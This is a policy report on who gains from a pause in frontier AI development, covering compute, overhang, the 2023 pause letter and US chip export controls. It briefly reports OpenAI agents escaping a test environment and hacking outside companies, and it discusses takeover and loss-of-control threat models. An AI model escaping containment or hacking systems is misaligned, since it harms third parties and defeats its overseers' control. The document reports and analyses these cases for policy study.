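# Who Gains from a Pause in Frontier AI: Leading Companies, Rival States or Open Models

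## What a pause restricts and what continues

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general AI models at a given date and the work of building stronger ones. A pause would halt that work for a set time or until developers meet some condition. Most proposals for a pause start from the fear that companies will build systems they cannot control before anyone knows how to make them safe. Supporters want the extra time for safety research, legislation or talks between governments.

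A pause also affects how competitors rank. If the leader stops and a follower does not, the follower narrows the gap. If both stop, the leader keeps its place while the rule holds, and whoever has prepared best moves first when it ends. Three groups could gain: the incumbents, meaning the companies at the frontier when the pause begins; states outside the pause; and developers of open-weight models, who publish a model's trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. Which of them gains depends heavily on what the rule stops.

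### What drives progress

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three inputs to frontier progress: computing power, algorithms and data. Computing power, or "compute", means chips and the data centers and software needed to use them. The compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms get more performance out of the same chips and sometimes make new abilities possible. Progress also depends on the researchers who find these algorithms and, increasingly, on AI systems that help them.

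A ban on only the final training runs, the long computations that set the parameters of released models, would leave a company with most of its research budget and free to keep experimenting. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went on the final runs of released models. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. For two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the final runs' shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computation than of the spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

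A size threshold can also miss models that advance the frontier. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, in many cases far fewer, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier, and a ban on training runs above 10^26 operations would not have covered them.

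If a pause ruled out large training runs, algorithms might improve less than the spending figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traced 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a later rebalancing of model size against the quantity of training data. Both changes yield larger gains as runs get bigger, so if run sizes stopped growing, part of the apparently steady progress in algorithms would stop too. The 88% rests on extrapolation and is sensitive to how the LSTM would have scaled, and the period ends before AI systems did much of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates training compute from experimental compute and notes that a shortage of experimental compute could hold research back however much labor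 is available. A rule that also limited experiments would therefore slow progress much more than a rule that limited only final runs.

AI assistance is the input that has changed most recently. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent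 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Whatever the right number, a ban on training would stop Claude from improving, but Anthropic could still use it for research. New ideas and chips would accumulate during the pause and be ready for use when it ended. Critics of the 2023 call for a pause warned about this "overhang".

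### Four targets for a rule

A rule can restrict training, internal use of models, public release, or computing power. People often call any of these restrictions a "pause", though only some of them stop AI from becoming more capable.

Restricting training comes closest to the ordinary meaning of a pause. OpenAI paused its own model training in July 2026, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the pause, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Existing models can stay in service during such a pause. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a blunt way to enforce one. It would require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving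 no chips for training. The group sees two gaps in this approach. Companies could generate training data in advance and store it for later, and human engineers would continue making existing models cheaper to run.

The same proposals include a rule on internal use, which would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could keep training models, but they could not use the newest one to help build its successor. Customers would probably get each model before its maker's researchers could use it for AI research. This rule looks harder to enforce, because an auditor would have to read a model's activity and decide whether it counts as AI research.

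Limits on public release restrict the least, because the company keeps training models and using them itself. Outsiders lose access, including competitors who would have trained their own models on the new model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Withholding a model may be wise. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report such fears. But a company that withholds a model and keeps training has not paused frontier development, and it may even be extending its lead without outsiders seeing it.

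Limits on computing power restrict the most activities, because final training runs, experiments and AI research assistants all need chips. Customers and safety researchers need them too, so they would also face shortages. The effect of a limit depends as much on which companies it covers as on how strict it is. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A pause that covered only those five would leave much of the world's hardware unrestricted, though any single rival might still be unable to gather enough of it for a frontier project.

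Some danger continues under every version of a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) separates the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, which accumulates each month, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A halt to capability work removes the danger from training, but the danger from use remains and falls only as safety research progresses.

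### Pausing and pacing

In this report, pacing means slowing the rise of frontier capability without halting it. The AI Futures Project defines pacing more broadly, as controlling when models above a given capability level arrive, which includes a full stop as the extreme case. Its middle option fits the narrower definition used here. Companies would give at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results they publish, which leaves about 5% for work on capability.

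Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different restriction in November 2026. Laboratories would share a limit on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a raw model predicts text, until their ability to monitor and understand models had caught up, 机器之心 reported. Developers could still make models more capable through later training or by letting them compute for longer when answering. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had backed a more cautious statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that ever became necessary, but did not specify when that would be, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

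Any follower that keeps making progress of its own will eventually catch up with a leader that halts. A leader that only slows down can stay ahead if it still advances at least as fast as the follower does through independent research.

### Measuring a lead

Suppose two developers each gain one point a month on an ability index, and the leader is six points ahead. The capability gap, the difference in ability at one moment, is six points. The calendar lag, the time since the leader had the follower's current ability, is six months. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped, and neither the gap nor the lag is enough to determine it.

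If the follower did all its own research at a steady speed, it would catch up in six months. Now suppose that only 0.2 of its monthly point comes from its own research. The other 0.8 comes from diffusion, meaning the leader's published ideas, model outputs or stolen secrets. Once the leader stops, the stock of things to copy starts to run out. If diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, as in Gan's simplest case, the chase goes like this:

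| Months after the leader stops | Capability gap (points) | Follower's speed (points a month) | Calendar lag (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 9.8 |
| 12 | about 0 | 0.20 | 12.0 |

The follower needs twelve months to close the six-month lag. The calendar lag in the last column can mislead anyone reading the news during a pause, because it grows even as the follower catches up. The leader reached each level before the halt, and time has kept passing since.

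Nobody has measured the 80% diffusion share in this example. Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgments that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American work halted. In the constant-speed case, catching up takes a year if diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress with a four-month lead, or 58% with an eight-month lead. A follower whose own research was speeding up, through more chips or better AI assistants, would need less time than the table shows.

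How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points on its capabilities index, or four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. One plausible reason for the difference is that developers can tune a model to a public test, which suggests that public scores make open models look closer to closed ones than they are.

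### The field in December 2026

The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the frontier, while the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max ranked near the top of coding and agent leaderboards in August, according to CEPA, a policy institute. The gap is larger in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models. These comparisons use models that outsiders can test, and the leading American companies have better ones. Anthropic has disclosed three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public release. OpenAI has published a training curve that includes an unreleased November model. The published lags therefore probably understate the American lead,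 unless Chinese developers are holding back models of similar strength.

### What it means to gain ground

A competitor can gain capability, market share or bargaining power, and a pause can increase one while reducing another. The simplest gain is in capability, where the follower narrows its gap to the leader.

Market share can shift even when capabilities don't change. CEPA reports that DeepSeek's V4 Flash performs close to Anthropic's best coding model and charges about 28 cents for output that costs $25 elsewhere. If the best models stopped improving, buyers would have less reason to pay extra for the newest one and price would matter more, which would favor cheap open-weight models. But a pause could also make incumbents richer if they had to move their chips from research to serving customers, because they would have more to sell and lower research costs.

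Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms because of what one could do. A government that depends on a single company for its best AI has little bargaining power with it. A state that could quickly break out of an agreement has a lot of bargaining power with its partners, and gains more over time. As Gan points out, computing power keeps growing during a pause that both sides respect, so each month the follower would need less time to close the same gap.

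The possible gainers also overlap. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai are Chinese companies that publish open weights, so their progress looks like a gain for both China and open models. If Beijing told its companies to stop publishing weights, China's developers might keep their gains while users of open models elsewhere lost access to the newest models.

### Two definitions of catastrophe

Whether any of these gains is good depends on what one is trying to prevent. Under the extinction-focused definition, catastrophe means human extinction or an irreversible loss of control to AI. This includes an AI takeover that leaves people alive but permanently unable to decide humanity's future. It is difficult to tell when control has been irreversibly lost. The AI Futures Project contrasts a late marker, more than a billion people dead, with early ones, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch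 off the company's own data center or a US government that can no longer shut down AI companies. The early markers are vaguer, but governments may have lost the power to intervene long before the late one is reached.

Under the concentration-focused definition, catastrophe means that a company, a state or a small group gains lasting control over everyone else. The AI may work exactly as its owners intend. The two definitions differ in who ends up in control, so if a group seized power with AI and then permanently lost control of the AI, the extinction-focused definition would apply.

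A pause that left one careful company far ahead could therefore count as a success under the first definition and a step toward catastrophe under the second. Gan's model shows this conflict clearly, because it defines catastrophe as a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI and counts strategic control over a rival as a benefit to each government.

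## The 2023 call for a six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), still the best-known call for a pause. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. It has 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

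FLI wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Developers could keep improving and selling their existing systems. The letter also called for changes that would outlast the pause, such as new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) suggested that a limit on the computation used in a training run could serve as the test, and said that only "a very small pool of actors" could exceed it. A limit set at GPT-4's level would have stopped OpenAI, which had already reached it, from going further, while other developers could have kept scaling up until they reached it too. Even with perfect compliance, they could have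 caught up with OpenAI but not overtaken it.

A six-month pause might still have delayed OpenAI very little. Sam Altman told an audience at MIT in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. Google, however, planned to release its next model, Gemini, that fall, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter still thinks a pause is needed*. Some of Gemini's training probably fell within the six months. If Google intended Gemini to be more powerful than GPT-4, the pause would have held back OpenAI's closest rival while OpenAI was between large training runs.

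### What the developers did

Nobody paused. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause when the letter came out (Mollman, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*, 2023). Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July, but the model was weaker than GPT-4, so the proposed pause would not have applied to it. By late September, OpenAI had introduced a new image generator, DALL-E 3, and was preparing to add visual features to GPT-4. Amazon announced that month that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic (Gizmodo, *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI*, 2023).

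Musk signed the letter while setting up a competitor. A state filing lists Musk as a director of X.AI Corporation and gives its founding date as March 9, 2023, 13 days before the date on the letter. IndustryWeek, which described the filing, also relayed a report that Musk had bought thousands of processors for an AI project at Twitter. Musk introduced the company in July, with a team drawn from DeepMind, Microsoft and elsewhere, according to Fortune (2023). Three years later, an opposing lawyer in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI asked why Musk had signed without disclosing the new company. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter", Lopatto and Robertson (2026) reported from the courtroom. None of this proves a motive, but a newcomer with chips and no model had an obvious interest in a rule that stopped the leaders while letting newcomers build models up to the level of GPT-4.

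Chinese developers also continued, though they needed official approval before offering a chatbot to the public. After getting approval, Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone at the end of August. In an interview for Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, cited the Chinese process as proof that governments can slow the release of AI when they want to. But the process applied only to products, so a company could keep training while it waited for approval.

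FLI had more success in politics. When the six months ended, its press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI Development* (2023), pointed to a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. In the same release, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained that no new laws had passed. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing one. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote of the companies that "If anything they have sped up". But Altman and Musk have since backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive for a slowdown, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon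 Musk back calls to put brakes on 'reckless' AI development* (2026).

This history is good evidence that a public appeal without government backing will not stop companies that expect their rivals to continue. FLI itself thought that laboratories might want a pause but feel unable to take one alone. The history offers almost no evidence about who gains from a pause, because no leading company paused and so nobody could observe how fast followers would catch up or what would happen when work resumed. It also doesn't show that a binding rule would have failed. On those questions there are only arguments, many of them made in response to the letter.

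### Three objections

Many critics expected a pause to let rivals catch up. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten that summarizes a 2023 debate about pausing AI, presents the argument that if America pauses and China does not, China gets closer while America stays where it was. It makes the same point about companies. Those that care most about safety are the most likely to obey, so they lose ground to the others if the pause is badly enforced.

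FLI replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That may well have been true in 2023, but the argument only supports a short pause, and FLI also conceded that the governance work it wanted would take longer than six months. A pause long enough to finish that work might also give a rival time to catch up.

Tegmark instead called the China problem "overhyped". He argued that the Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in control and fears that a Chinese company could build a superintelligence and overthrow it. China had already cracked down on its technology companies harder than the United States had. That fear gives Beijing a reason to supervise its developers closely, but a weaker reason to hold them below the frontier once the Americans have stopped, since a supervised company can still catch up.

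Other critics thought a pause would protect incumbents. FLI's policy proposals included registration of large concentrations of computing power, audits, and licenses that developers would receive only after proving their systems safe. Big companies can afford these requirements more easily than small ones. Quintin Pope, another participant in the 2023 debate, saw centralized power as the biggest threat from AI. He opposed rules that concentrate power in a few large, supposedly safer companies, and would have supported rules that help small laboratories catch up. FLI also counted concentrated economic power among the harms of AI, so the two sides disagreed about which rules would produce it.

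These two objections apply to different kinds of pause. If a rule binds only the leaders, outsiders gain on them. If it caps everyone at the same level and requires a license to go higher, the leaders may lose their technical edge, but they keep their customers, their chips and the best chance of getting the first license. The pause the letter called for would have started as a cap on everyone, but it would have restrained only the leaders if developers abroad had ignored it.

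A third worry was that dangerous work would move to less careful places. The AI researcher Nora Belrose developed this argument most fully, in an essay for the same debate. Belrose thought a real pause would probably cover some Western countries and leave out others. *Pause For Thought* quotes Belrose's predictions at length, and several of them concern movement across borders:

- Illegal laboratories in the pausing countries would rent hardware abroad to avoid detection.
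- The researchers who worried least about safety would take jobs with laboratories in countries outside the pause, and could do so remotely.
- Governments outside the pause would put money into AI to get ahead while they could.

In each case the work moves to people who care less about safety than those who stopped. Any estimate of how much work would move is a guess. It depends on how much a laboratory needs huge data centers, which are hard to hide or relocate. Export controls on chips could also limit the movement. David Manheim, who took the other side, argued that most treaties do some good even when some activity escapes them. Belrose thought that most treaties of this kind fail, and that one strong enough to work would require a degree of global tyranny.

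Belrose also expected a pause to damage alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers would have to test ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose thought the field had faced a similar problem before large language models, when researchers had little to experiment on and produced theories that mostly did not hold up.

The pause might also end badly. As countries outside it caught up, governments inside it would come under pressure to lift it at once, and developers would rush to use whatever had built up during the pause. Belrose feared that one or a few AI systems would then pull far ahead and hold immense power. This would be a catastrophe under the extinction-focused definition if the systems escaped human control, and under the concentration-focused definition if they obeyed the company that restarted fastest.

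### Overhang and the leader's advantage

Belrose's fear of a sudden jump depends on overhang, the chips and ideas that accumulate during a pause, and people disagree about how quickly developers could use them. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets out two simplified possibilities. In one, the developer quickly returns to where it would have been without a pause. In the other, it resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause leaves it permanently a year behind. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not know where.

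The same choice determines how a pause changes the leader's lead. In the earlier example, the leader is six points ahead and both developers gain a point a month. The table shows where the leader would stand if it alone stopped for 12 months and then restarted, once any jump is over. It compares a follower that does all its own research with one that gets 80% of its progress from the leader.

| | Leader resumes at its old rate | Leader returns to its old path |
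| --- | --- | --- |
| Follower does all its own research | 6 points behind | 6 points ahead |
| Follower gets 80% of its progress from the leader | about level | about 12 points ahead |

The independent follower gains 12 points during the pause and passes the leader halfway through. If the leader then resumes at its old rate, it is six points behind. If it instead jumps to where it would have been without the pause, it gains 12 points almost at once and regains its original lead.

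The copying follower does worse. After a year it reaches the leader's old level and has almost nothing left to copy, so if the leader then jumps 12 points, its new lead is twice as large as its original one. That lead would shrink as the follower started copying again. The jump would take some time, and the independent follower would stay ahead until it was complete.

The fear of a sudden jump after a pause therefore conflicts with the fear of a lost lead. The more progress a leader can make up after a pause, the less ground it loses, but the larger the jump when it restarts. A critic can reasonably worry about some of each effect, but not about both in full. If every developer stops and restarts together, their order stays the same whether or not they make up the lost progress.

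The world's stock of AI computing power could grow about 2.5-fold during a 12-month pause in all frontier training. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate and chipmakers sold 1 unit of computing power in the last quarter before the pause, they would sell 1.26, 1.58, 1.99 and 2.50 units in the next four quarters, or 7.3 in total. The chips already in the world when the pause began would come to about 4.9 units, assuming that earlier sales grew at the same rate and that nobody retires old chips. The total would therefore rise from 4.9 to 12.2 units.

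A developer that kept its share of the world's chips could then begin with a training run 2.5 times the size of its last one. Without the pause, the largest runs would have grown about fivefold over the year, if the trend in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had continued. To come close to catching up fully in raw computing power, the developer would have to double the share of its chips used for the run or let the run last twice as long. Doubling the share looks feasible, because final training runs use less than half of research computing.

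### Replies to the overhang argument

That calculation assumes that chip purchases will keep growing at the same rate even when customers can't use the chips to train better models. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay drafted in August 2023, disputes this on the grounds that a pause would reduce investment in chip design and factories, and the factories would produce fewer chips. The price-performance of graphics chips rose only about 1.3-fold a year between 2006 and 2021, doubling about every 2.5 years. Most of a 2.5-fold yearly rise has to come from buyers spending more or from chip designs improving faster than they used to, and a pause could weaken both.

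This reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Companies today could use new chips to run existing models for paying customers, so a halt to training alone would still leave a large market for chips. A limit on total computing power would cut demand much more and leave a smaller overhang.

Ideas may not build up during a pause as easily as chips. AI Impacts suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same amount of computation in 2018 would have been. The weaker the 2018 model, the more progress has depended on discovering new methods, and the less extra chips could replace them. Developers also learn from each large run how to do the next, so skipping a size probably sets them back somewhat. New models bring in revenue, attract researchers and generate data, and a paused developer would miss some of each. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* adds that many of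 these steps have to happen in order. Working through them after a pause could take nearly as long as it would have without one.

AI assistants complicate this reply. In 2023 a paused laboratory would have relied almost entirely on people for new ideas, whereas today its existing models could keep doing research. Some ideas would need large training runs to test, but a developer could still come out of the pause with a long list of ideas to try. The overhang of ideas could therefore be bigger than people assumed in 2023, and leading companies would hold most of it because they have the best assistants.

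AI Impacts doubts that a really good precedent for a pause exists, meaning a technology whose main input kept growing while some outside force held the technology back. The nearest case may be the land speed record. World War II interrupted attempts on it in 1939, and apart from a new record in 1947, little changed until 1963. Aircraft makers had developed jet engines in the meantime, and once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very fast for two years, though it did not quite return to its prewar trend. Very few people were competing for the record, which makes it a poor guide to an industry with as much money in it as AI.

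FLI's own precedent was the halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Scientists ended that halt after a 1975 conference at Asilomar by prohibiting certain experiments and writing rules for others. Temporary bans often give way to regulation like this, and some never end. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, pointed to bans on above-ground nuclear tests and on kinds of genetic engineering that were supposed to be temporary. When regulation replaces a ban, there is little room for a jump in progress. These cases make a full rebound look less likely, but they can't rule it out for AI, where the main input grows unusually fast and the reward for restarting first is unusually large.

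Governments can at least choose how a pause ends. AI Impacts recommends deciding in advance what follows a ceiling on training, and suggests safety tests for large runs or a ceiling that rises gradually. A gradual rise would spread the jump after the pause over more time. If the ceiling bound only the leader, a gradual rise would also give the follower longer to benefit from having narrowed the gap.

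### The surgical pause

If a pause can use up a lead, the leader should choose carefully when to pause. *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause" as an improvement on the letter's immediate six-month pause. The leader keeps going until just before AI becomes dangerous, then stops for almost as long as its lead. If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West would stop for slightly less than two years. Safety researchers would have that time to study the most capable models that are still safe, and the West would still restart ahead.

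A single leading company could do this alone, because it would be giving up only its own lead, though agreements with others would allow more time. According to *Pause For Thought*, OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised something similar, and the paper describes these promises as believable to varying degrees.

To set the length of a pause, the leader has to know its rival's catch-up time, but published figures are usually calendar lags. In the earlier example, catching up took six months without copying and 12 with it. A leader that expected a copier but faced an independent rival would stop for 12 months and restart six points behind, unless it could jump back to its old path. A leader that made the opposite mistake would restart six months too early and give up that time for safety research for no benefit. Catch-up time is also hard to estimate because rivals can hide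 their best models and their research may speed up during the pause. The leader also has to subtract the months it needs to restart a large training run.

Knowing when to begin a pause is harder still. Tegmark compared the companies to drivers speeding toward a cliff in fog too thick to see the edge. A leader could stop after it has already built the model it feared, or so early that it uses up its lead studying models that teach researchers less about the dangerous ones. If the leader is six months ahead and its estimate of when dangerous models will arrive could be a year off in either direction, a single six-month pause would probably miss the period it was meant for.

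Supporters of the surgical pause answer this by being very cautious about both numbers, which means stopping earlier and for less time, and so losing part of the benefit. A company could instead stop when a test first shows that a model has a specified dangerous ability. It would no longer need to predict a date, but it would need a test that detects the ability while the model is still safe to study, and it would still have to guess how long its rivals need to catch up.

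## US chip export controls as a slowdown imposed on China

The 2023 call for a pause produced almost no evidence about how fast followers catch up. The closest thing to a test is the US export controls, which restrict the followers instead of the leaders. Since October 2022 they have limited China's access to advanced AI chips, while American developers have bought as many as they could get. How far behind Chinese developers stayed, and how they avoided falling further behind, gives some idea of how fast they would advance if American developers paused.

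### Four years of controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export the most advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, to China. A year later it added more kinds of chipmaking machines and extended the license requirement for such machines to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a license to ship advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries abroad, according to another law firm, Greenberg Traurig (2026).

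The policy then wavered. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it easier to sell China some chips, including Nvidia's H200. Officials now judge such sales case by case instead of presuming they should be refused, Baker McKenzie reported. The new rule (Federal Register, 2026) caps shipments of each chip to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to US customers. It also makes buyers responsible for preventing unauthorized remote access to the chips.

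A Chinese developer that can rent advanced American chips in a Malaysian data center does not need to import them. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the latest rule, in force since November 19, 2026, is meant to close this route by requiring licenses where Chinese companies would get large amounts of computing power from such chips in foreign data centers.

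Some chips may also have reached Chinese companies without the required licenses. Quartz (2026) reported that after Washington stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips through their subsidiaries there. The Commerce Department responded in May 2026 with guidance that the 2023 license requirement had applied all along. The Business Times relays a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. Renting chips is different from smuggling them, but the more chips Chinese developers could use by either route, the less their progress shows about how they would do without them.

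### Why measures of the gap disagree

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". In March 2026 it was 2.7% on the Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

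The percentage means very little because Arena scores, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point, and only the differences between them matter. If the Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, the same 39 points would become a gap of 8.4%. Under the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. Both models can handle many of the things people ask a chatbot, so votes can split almost equally even if one model is much better at hard tasks. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a model may rank high partly because it has been adapted to the Arena.

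Two months later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government body that tests AI models, reached a very different result. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier. Its method gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI fitted these scores to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then drew a trend line through each country's best models and measured the gap between the lines in months. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

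DeepSeek's own benchmark results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests, as some of CAISI's scores show:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond: science questions, public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs, public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
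| ARC-AGI-2: abstract puzzles, semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench: moving software to another programming language, private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking challenges, assembled by CAISI | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek V4 is close to the American models on the public tests and far behind on the others. This is partly a ceiling effect, because a model that already scores 96% has little room to extend its lead. But the contrast remains when the scores are compared as odds. GPT-5.5's odds of answering a science question correctly are roughly 2.7 times DeepSeek's, while its odds of solving an abstract puzzle are about 4.4 times DeepSeek's. Training that targets well-known tests, or test questions that leak into training data, could explain the remaining difference.

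CAISI belongs to the same department that runs the export controls, which is a reason for some caution. Still, it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and other researchers have found similar lags. Epoch AI, which also combines many benchmarks into a single index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag ranged from four months to 14, and American companies developed every model that reached the frontier. In hacking, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

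Later percentages look much better for China. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, estimated the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May. That one-month drop probably reflects when companies happened to release models more than any change in how fast they work. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%.

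The same Chinese model can be described as level with the US frontier or months behind it. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated the model's lag on two indexes. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on the index from the company Artificial Analysis, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, which accounts for each benchmark's difficulty.

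The broad tests suggest that publicly released Chinese models trail American ones by about four to eight months. These calendar lags look backward. scaling01 also projected that Chinese models would reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a range of about nine to 14 months. The projected lag is longer because the Chinese trend line rises more slowly than the American one. The projection also assumes that American companies keep producing new models that Chinese companies can learn from, but they would not do so in a pause.

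### A small lag despite a large compute deficit

A lag of about seven months is surprisingly short given how little computing power went into the Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as OpenAI's o4-mini, released seven months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10^24 operations, that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 16 times as many, and that xAI's Grok 4, released that July, took about 120 times as many.

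The largest training runs grow fivefold each year, so a 16-fold deficit corresponds to about 20 months of growth and a 120-fold deficit to about three years. If Chinese developers had followed the American path with fewer chips, they should have been well over a year behind.

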